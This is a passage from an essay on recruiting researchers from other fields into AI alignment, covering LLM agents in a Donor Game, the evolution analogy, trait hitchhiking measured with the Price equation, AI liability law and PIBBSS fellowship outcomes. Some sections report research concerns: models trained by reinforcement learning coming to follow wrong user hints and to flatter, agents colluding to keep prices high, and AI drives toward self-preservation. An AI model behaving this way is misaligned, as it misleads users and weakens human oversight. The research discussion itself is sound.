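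Biologists study indirect reciprocity with the Donor Game, in which a donor can give up an amount c to give another player a larger amount b. Suppose players help only those who have helped others, and a donor knows the recipient's record with probability q. If qb > c, this strategy can resist players who never give. If b is twice c, for example, q must be more than one half.

Players who help everyone, including cheats, can gradually replace those who check reputations, and then the cheats return. A more stable norm lets players refuse to help a cheat without losing their own good reputation. Players applying this norm have to know how the recipient treated others and how those others had behaved.

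Vallinder and Hughes put 12 copies of the same model into each group and gave each copy 10 units of a resource. When one agent donated to another, the recipient received twice what the donor gave up. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and then wrote their own. This continued for ten generations. No two agents met twice, so an agent could not repay a gift directly. Donors saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps.

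The researchers ran the game five times with each of three models. Only the groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became richer on average over the generations, and only in three of the five runs. In those three, agents gave away 50% to 54% of their resources on average in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group needs a minimum level of early generosity to avoid sliding into mutual selfishness.

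Another version of the game let donors spend some of their resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. The table shows the change in donations in each model's best run of the basic game, and how often agents used punishment when they had the option.

| Model | Average change in share donated, per generation | Encounters with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.35% | 0.06% |
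| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +1.23% | 14.29% |
| GPT-4o | −1.65% | 1.65% |

Groups of Gemini agents punished so often that they ended up much poorer. Groups of Claude agents became richer when punishment was available, although they hardly ever used it. The threat of punishment may explain this gain, but results varied so much between runs that chance could also explain it.

The theory was right about which information mattered. When donors could see only one step back, cooperation grew less among the Claude agents, and the gains among the Gemini agents disappeared. Vallinder and Hughes note that the longer record may simply have given agents more information about the group as a whole. They also tested only one game, with groups made up of a single model, and all three models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems. The game transferred, along with a good idea of what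 to vary in it, but the human finding did not transfer reliably, since two of the three models failed to develop lasting cooperation.

People do not always want AI agents to cooperate more. For example, companies' agents could cooperate to keep prices high. Vallinder and Hughes leave open how to train agents that cooperate only when it benefits society.

Matthew Lutz came to the fellowship from research on army ants, which link their bodies together to form bridges. No ant has a plan of the bridge, and someone who studied a single ant would not expect ants to build one. Lutz asked whether groups of language models might likewise develop abilities, or fail in ways, that tests of a single model would miss. Ants respond mostly to touch and scent, whereas a language model can read a description of the whole group and plan accordingly, so researchers cannot use ants to predict what groups of models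 will do. The ants are still a good reason to test models in groups. Vallinder and Hughes's results are another, because copies of the same model cooperated in some runs and not in others.

### Whether human evolution predicts what training will do

Researchers who see human evolution as a warning about AI training often cite contraception. Some of them also predict that as AI systems become much more capable, their abilities will extend to new situations but their good behaviour will not, which is called a "sharp left turn".

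Critics reply that evolution and training work too differently for this comparison to hold. Natural selection changed the genome, which only sets up a brain and some basic drives. People then learned most of what they know within their lifetimes, far faster than selection could correct them, and passed it on through culture. Training adjusts the network's parameters directly, and developers can inspect the results and intervene. To reproduce the human case, developers would have to build a second learning process inside the system, leave human values out of its objective, give it far more optimising power than the outer training process and let it run unsupervised.

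Another objection is that genetic fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and was never a goal that any organism was supposed to hold. Selection favoured traits such as affection for children and a liking for sweet food, and people still have these traits after becoming vastly more capable. On this view, human history is weak evidence that an AI system would keep the values it was trained to have.

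The comparison may have become more apt since critics first made these points. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, and this reasoning is a little like a second process of learning and search inside the first. But the likeness is only partial, because developers still choose the rewards and can read much of the reasoning. Human evolution shows that such a mismatch is possible, but not how likely it is in an AI system, because that depends on features that differ between the two processes.

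A related argument is that competition between AI systems will give them the drives of evolved animals, such as self-preservation and dominance. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025) reply in *The Selfish Machine* that developing AI is more like domesticating animals than like natural selection. Developers choose which systems to keep and can select for obedience and against aggression.

### An equation from evolutionary biology

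Breeders do not get only what they select for, however. Darwin wrote that a breeder who selects for one peculiarity will almost certainly change other parts of the animal without meaning to. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found the same effect in language models trained by reinforcement learning, and described it with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average value of a trait changes between generations:

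change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows some trait, such as flattery, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Their covariance, Cov(ω, s), is positive if training makes answers with more of the trait more likely. The last term averages any change in an answer's own score. It is zero for a trait that can be judged from the text alone, because the same words are equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote them.

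Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are flattering and score 1, while the rest score 0. A training step makes each flattering answer 1.5 times as likely and each of the others 0.875 times as likely. The covariance between an answer's score and this multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the share of flattering answers rises by 0.1, from 20% to 30%. This happens even if the reward isn't based on flattery, as long as flattering answers tend to earn more of it.

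Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt also contained a hint from the user, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the experiment. They then measured how much a wrong hint shifted the model towards a wrong answer. After training, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. With four options to choose from, following such hints is correct more often than guessing, so training favoured it even though following hints was not itself rewarded. The equation closely matched the change the researchers measured from separate samples.

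The match is less impressive than a successful forecast would be, because the equation is true by algebra and nobody can calculate ω until the training step has produced the new model. Researchers can still use the equation to monitor which unwanted traits a training run is strengthening.

The Price equation also avoids the dispute over human evolution, because it requires only a population whose members become more or less common. Soubki and colleagues, who work in a department of applied mathematics and theoretical physics, derived a formula from their own definitions and were surprised to find that it was the Price equation. Biology gave them an interpretation and worked examples, but they did not need a biologist on the team to use the equation.

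### Liability law

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and former PIBBSS fellow, worked on what AI companies should pay when their systems cause harm. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when nobody knows what precautions would have made a system safe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes strict liability instead, so that a company whose system causes certain kinds of harm has to pay even if it was careful. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

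Strict liability does not deter a company from risking a disaster so large that neither the company nor any insurer could pay for the damage. Weil proposes collecting the money earlier. When a system causes a smaller accident of a kind that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the company took.

Suppose a company's release of an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost is $1 million. If the release also has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a smaller accident that reveals the danger, punitive damages of $100 million for that accident would make the company face the full expected cost in advance. The company would then have a financial reason to spend up to $1 million to remove the risk.

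Weil's proposal applies to the companies that build neural networks, so Weil did not have to translate any ideas to the networks themselves. It assumes that companies respond to expected costs, and it does not depend on AI systems resembling brains or animals. Developing it required detailed knowledge of tort law, which supports the commenters who told Gates that social scientists and lawyers can use their training in governance. The proposal gives developers a reason to solve alignment but does not include a method for solving it.

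The main objection is that courts would have to put a probability on a disaster that has never happened, and experts' estimates of such probabilities differ by a factor of a thousand or more. American courts also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so judges or legislators would have to change the law first. And if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself, courts will have had no earlier case in which to make the company pay for the risk.

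## What the fellowships produced and whom to recruit

Weil, Clarke and Vallinder all did their research as PIBBSS fellows, but a few good projects cannot show how often a summer with an alignment mentor leads to useful work. We need to know how whole cohorts turned out to judge the fourth premise, that a programme can recruit and teach researchers from other fields within months, and the fifth, that this is a good use of mentors and money.

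### The first cohort

The 2022 fellowship had 121 applicants. The organisers gave about 60 of them a work task, interviewed about 40 and accepted 20. Six of the 20 knew almost nothing about AI risk, ten had heard of it but had not followed the technical discussion, and only four had technical exposure, so the programme reached outsiders. It attracted many strong candidates from philosophy, physics and the brain sciences, and somewhat fewer from biology and computational social science. It was least successful at attracting legal and political theorists, institutional economists and other theoretical social scientists, which the organisers called a missed opportunity.

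The organisers judged that six to ten fellows made interesting progress on a promising line of research. They also claimed a significant counterfactual effect on 12, meaning that the fellowship changed what those people went on to do or learn. Their main reason was that many fellows had known little about alignment beforehand. But people who apply for a fellowship on AI risk are already curious about it, so some of the 12 might have found another way into the field. Ten of the 14 mentors answered a survey. Eight said mentoring was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done, and six of those eight said it was better.

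Outsiders could check little of the research. The organisers singled out work on how brains shape their own rewards, on goal-directed behaviour as a dynamical system, and on how easily future AI systems could manipulate people. When a reader asked why they had not linked to any of it, they replied that only some teams had published. Other fellows had sent manuscripts to journals, were still working, or had mainly been helping a mentor to think. The organisers considered the shortage of published work their biggest shortcoming. They suspected it was partly because fellows who needed journal papers for their academic careers were slower to share unfinished ideas on a forum.

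### Which projects worked

The organisers' most useful finding concerns the kinds of project that worked. They sorted the 2022 projects into six areas, and the numbers are approximate:

| Area | Fellows | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 5 | 4 |
| Alignment of complex systems | 4 | 3 |
| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | 2 | 2 |
| Foundations of prosaic alignment | 5 | 5 |
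| Ethics of machine learning | 2 | 2 |
| Experiments in prosaic alignment | 2 | 2 |

Agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds are mostly conceptual subjects, and about half of those nine projects gained momentum. The organisers think this is because the fellows hardly had to change vocabulary. A philosopher who studies decision theory already asks what it means for an agent to have a goal, so the fellowship only had to steer them towards the versions of that question that matter for AI. But such work helps alignment only indirectly, by improving predictions about future systems or guiding later research on specifying goals.

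Prosaic alignment, which deals with systems built using today's machine-learning methods, was much harder. Fellows tried to apply cognitive science, evolutionary biology and statistical mechanics to problems such as interpretability and deception by AI systems. At the end of the summer, mentors were less excited about these projects than about the rest. A biologist who wants to apply natural selection to the training of a neural network first has to decide what corresponds to an organism, a generation and fitness, and there is no agreed way to match these terms. The projects in this area that gained momentum were mostly by fellows who already knew some machine learning. The organisers admitted they had not taught the others enough machine learning.

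Five projects are too few to establish this pattern, but it fits the cases in which outsiders later succeeded with neural networks. Clarke, for example, had already spent years building computational models of cancer. The 2022 results suggest that a few months are enough to teach a scientist why alignment matters, but often too short to teach them machine learning as well.

*Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, a review of a similar programme for theoretical research, explains that the programme's fellows had published no papers because they did not yet have results. It adds that papers from comparable programmes, including PIBBSS, seem to come mostly from projects centred on an experiment. Outsiders may therefore find conceptual projects the hardest to finish, even if these are the easiest to start.

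### What changed in 2023 and 2024

The organisers responded by choosing more experienced people. The 18 fellows of 2023 had on average about three more years of research experience than their predecessors, and most were finishing a doctorate or already had one. Fellows now wrote reports at the beginning, middle and end of the summer on their project's goal, how the work might reduce AI risk and how it might fail. They also worked together in Prague for six weeks and presented their results at a public symposium, which drew about 170 visitors.

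Ammann and Nešić were much happier with the research that year, and thought that more fellows had moved into AI risk because of the programme. One mentor reported learning a new theorem about when an agent would choose to keep its own way of making decisions. Another said that their fellow had sent pages of useful mathematics and philosophy every week with very little guidance. One of the listed projects has no written work. Most fellows studied natural systems, and the programme still attracted few people who study societies, though Weil, the law professor, was an exception.

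A few of the 2023 fellows had no mentor. The organisers allowed this when they liked the proposed research and had good evidence that the fellow could work independently, and they judged afterwards that it had gone well. This matters for the fifth premise because experienced mentors are scarce, and a senior scientist who needs little supervision takes less of their time than a talented student does.

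In 2024 the fellowship moved to a shared AI safety office in London for the whole three months. Twelve people took part, and more of them than before worked on present-day language models. Six of eight mentors rated the outcome of their project at 7 out of 10 or higher, and eight of nine said they were at least somewhat likely to mentor again. One mentor called a fellow's work "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", and the praise is believable because it is modest. The fellows wanted more technical support for experiments and more help after the summer ended. The organisers wanted a better balance of research directions in future, so the move towards language models and senior applicants had made the programme less varied.

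Ammann and Nešić mention fellows going on to OpenAI, Anthropic and the research group Epoch AI. PIBBSS's next call for applicants, *Apply to the 2025 PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship*, adds UK AISI, and by mid-2026 the organisers were also naming Oxford, Harvard and Google. These are impressive employers, but the lists don't show what share of fellows found such jobs. The summer 2026 fellows finished only a few months ago, so it is too early to learn much from their careers.

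### How good this evidence is

Nearly all of these results come from people who ran the programme and needed funding to run it again. They were candid about its failures, which makes their reports more credible, but they also decided what counted as interesting progress. The mentors had volunteered, and those who enjoyed the summer may have been more likely to answer the survey. In 2023 the organisers changed the applicants, the reports and the working arrangements at the same time, so nobody can tell which change improved the research.

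The larger problem is that outside observers can't tell the effects of selection from those of training. If a programme picks 20 excellent scientists who want to work on AI risk, many of them will do good work in the field afterwards, even if the programme teaches them nothing.

A fairer test would compare the fellows with the finalists whom the organisers turned down. In 2022 the organisers interviewed about 40 people and accepted 20, so about 20 were turned down. Two years later, a researcher could count how many people in each group worked on alignment, and have outside experts rate their publications without knowing who had been a fellow. The accepted group would still have started out stronger, so the most informative comparison is between people just above and just below the cut. Better still, the organisers could draw lots among the borderline candidates.

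One cohort would be too small to show whether a fellowship had an effect. Suppose 12 of 20 fellows and 6 of 20 rejected finalists ended up in alignment. Even if the fellowship had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in nine. Pooling several years would help. New jobs in AI safety also keep appearing while the fellows are still in training, a difficulty that a forum user called zeming learner raises about talent programmes in general. A programme may have helped someone win an existing job or helped to create the job. Shai and Riechers founded Simplex, which employs other people, and a simple count of placements would miss those jobs.

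The fifth premise also needs a cost estimate. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) records that Open Philanthropy recommended three grants to the fellowship in April 2025, worth $1,686,290 in total. If the grants paid for one cohort of 20, each place cost about $84,000. If they paid for two cohorts of that size, each place cost about half that. To judge whether the money was well spent, a funder would need the same figures for people already trained in machine learning, including their mentors' hours.

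### Wentworth's case for physicists

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents and abstraction, thinks the field has been recruiting the wrong people. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He says they work on problems where progress is easy to see and avoid the ones most likely to determine whether humanity survives advanced AI. He takes this claim as his starting point and links to his arguments for it elsewhere.

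Wentworth explains the pattern with two invented graduates. Alice works on how to make an AI system reveal what it knows, even if someone has tampered with the sensors people would use to check. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, gets some small results and keeps his funding. After enough rounds, the field consists mostly of Bobs, whether or not Bob's problem matters. He adds that many newcomers glimpse the hard problem, see no way to begin, and switch to something easier without quite noticing.

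He proposes recruiting people who can see a way to begin. In his experience these are most often physicists, and he thinks recruits need roughly the skill of a physics postdoc. He doesn't insist on the degree, as he has only an undergraduate one himself. After trying to train people who lacked the background, he concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He blames the shortage of suitable people on the student clubs of effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good, because he thinks the clubs send the field ordinary science students from ordinary universities. He wants the physicists to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that the field's tastes don't pull them towards easier problems.

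In the comments, Wentworth explained that he mainly meant the large amount of applied mathematics that physicists know, more than their raw intelligence. He said people usually make progress on a hard alignment problem by noticing that it resembles something they know and borrowing the tools that worked there. This argument for transfer depends on the third premise. Unlike the original case for PIBBSS, it relies on tools from mathematics and physics, and it doesn't require brains or societies to resemble AI systems. Vael Gates had leaned towards recruiting from the same fields.

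### The replies

Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, replied to *The Field of AI Alignment* that Wentworth was wrong about who the recruits were. Only about 20% of participants in the last four or so MATS programmes were undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. Applicants came mainly through personal recommendations, posts on X and online courses, while student groups ranked sixth. These figures weaken Wentworth's account of where people come from, but they don't show whether the recruits have the technical depth he wants, since a working professional may know no more physics than a student. Kidd, who has a physics doctorate, has written elsewhere that nobody needs a doctorate to do AI safety research.

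Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who has run AI safety training in France, said people had already more or less tested Wentworth's idea and it had failed. He had organised a symposium for medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad and students of the École normale supérieure in Paris. The people who lasted in the field were the motivated students rather than the top ones. They reasoned carefully, had read Yudkowsky's essays and were willing to publish their work online. Segerie's other example was Scott Aaronson, who spent time at OpenAI and, in Segerie's view, mostly applied techniques he already knew.

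Neither example tests the proposal very well. Segerie's students were much younger than postdocs, Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist, and another commenter pointed out that the French groups had not really tried to recruit doctoral students. But the complaint about Aaronson is serious for any programme that recruits experts. People with powerful tools look for problems that suit the tools, which is a form of the streetlight effect. The conceptual projects of 2022 may have gained momentum for this reason, since those fellows could keep asking questions their disciplines had taught them to ask.

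Aysja Johnson, a PIBBSS fellow in 2023, doubted that a lack of effort to recruit physicists was the real obstacle. Johnson thought the hard parts of alignment require creativity, independence, and the patience to stay confused for years with nothing to publish, as Einstein did before special relativity. Another commenter answered that famous scientists are a biased sample, because nobody remembers the equally obsessive people who failed. If Johnson is right, a three-month programme that ends with a symposium and a funder who wants regular results are both badly suited to finding creative, independent and patient researchers.

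Thomas Kwa disputed the idea that the field knows which problems are hard. Theorists' lists of them differ, and Paul Christiano once listed 27 points on which he disagreed with Yudkowsky. A researcher who refuses to give up on a supposedly hard problem may therefore spend years on something irrelevant, and Kwa guessed that this had done as much damage as the search for easy problems. He also thinks that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems that people can solve. Work on debate, Bob's topic, supports Kwa to some extent, because researchers kept working on the obfuscated-arguments problem until they had a partial answer from complexity theory.

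The most awkward reply for Wentworth came from Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise the Iliad conference that Wentworth held up as a model. Gietelink Oldenziel believes that mathematical work on alignment is neglected and may prove crucial, but he called blanket dismissals of other research silly. He called sparse autoencoders and debate valuable, and conceded that theory may arrive too late or fail. He also passed on a comment from Adam Shai of Simplex that "the test is what you can do with the ideas", and that people who disagree with the mainstream have to show it by doing better.

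Shai's own career is evidence against creating a separate community. He and Riechers brought a theory from physics, as Wentworth would like, and then tested it on the same transformer models everyone else studies. Separating researchers again, this time within alignment, could easily repeat the problems that Transformer attributed to the field's distance from universities.

Wentworth's worry about social pressure is still reasonable. On the same thread, a doctoral student in physics asked how to get started and feared that MATS would lead to the work Wentworth criticises. One person suggested PIBBSS. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another theorist, thought MATS would use up the student's energy and hope on fashionable topics and grant applications. Kidd disagreed about the value of mentors and critical colleagues, but accepted that new researchers have to apply for grants too soon. He wanted some of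 them to have one or two years of funding without conditions, which would protect unusual research without cutting the researchers off from everyone else.

### AI models as a source of expertise

The value of a recruited expert also depends on what alignment researchers can now get from an AI model. Someone who wanted to know what biologists have learned about robustness once had to find a biologist or read for weeks. Now they can get the main results from a model at once, along with suggestions for how those results might apply to a neural network. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one commenter already recommended asking language models whether an idea was new, because ordinary searches miss earlier versions that use different words. The prosaic projects of 2022 struggled to translate between vocabularies in this way. Recruits whose main advantage is textbook knowledge or a large stock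 of standard mathematical tools therefore add less now than they did then.

Models also carry out research tasks, and an agent can now write much of the code for an experiment that a fellow could not have programmed alone. This could make a biologist or an economist more useful to alignment, because a lack of machine-learning experience held back many of the early fellows. Fellows still need to be taught enough machine learning to notice when an experiment has tested the wrong thing.

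Fellows also have to choose a question worth three months of work, and experts know of past failures that may be hard to find in print. To select for this knowledge, an interviewer could show applicants a confidently worded, model-written comparison between their field and a neural network, and ask where the comparison fails.
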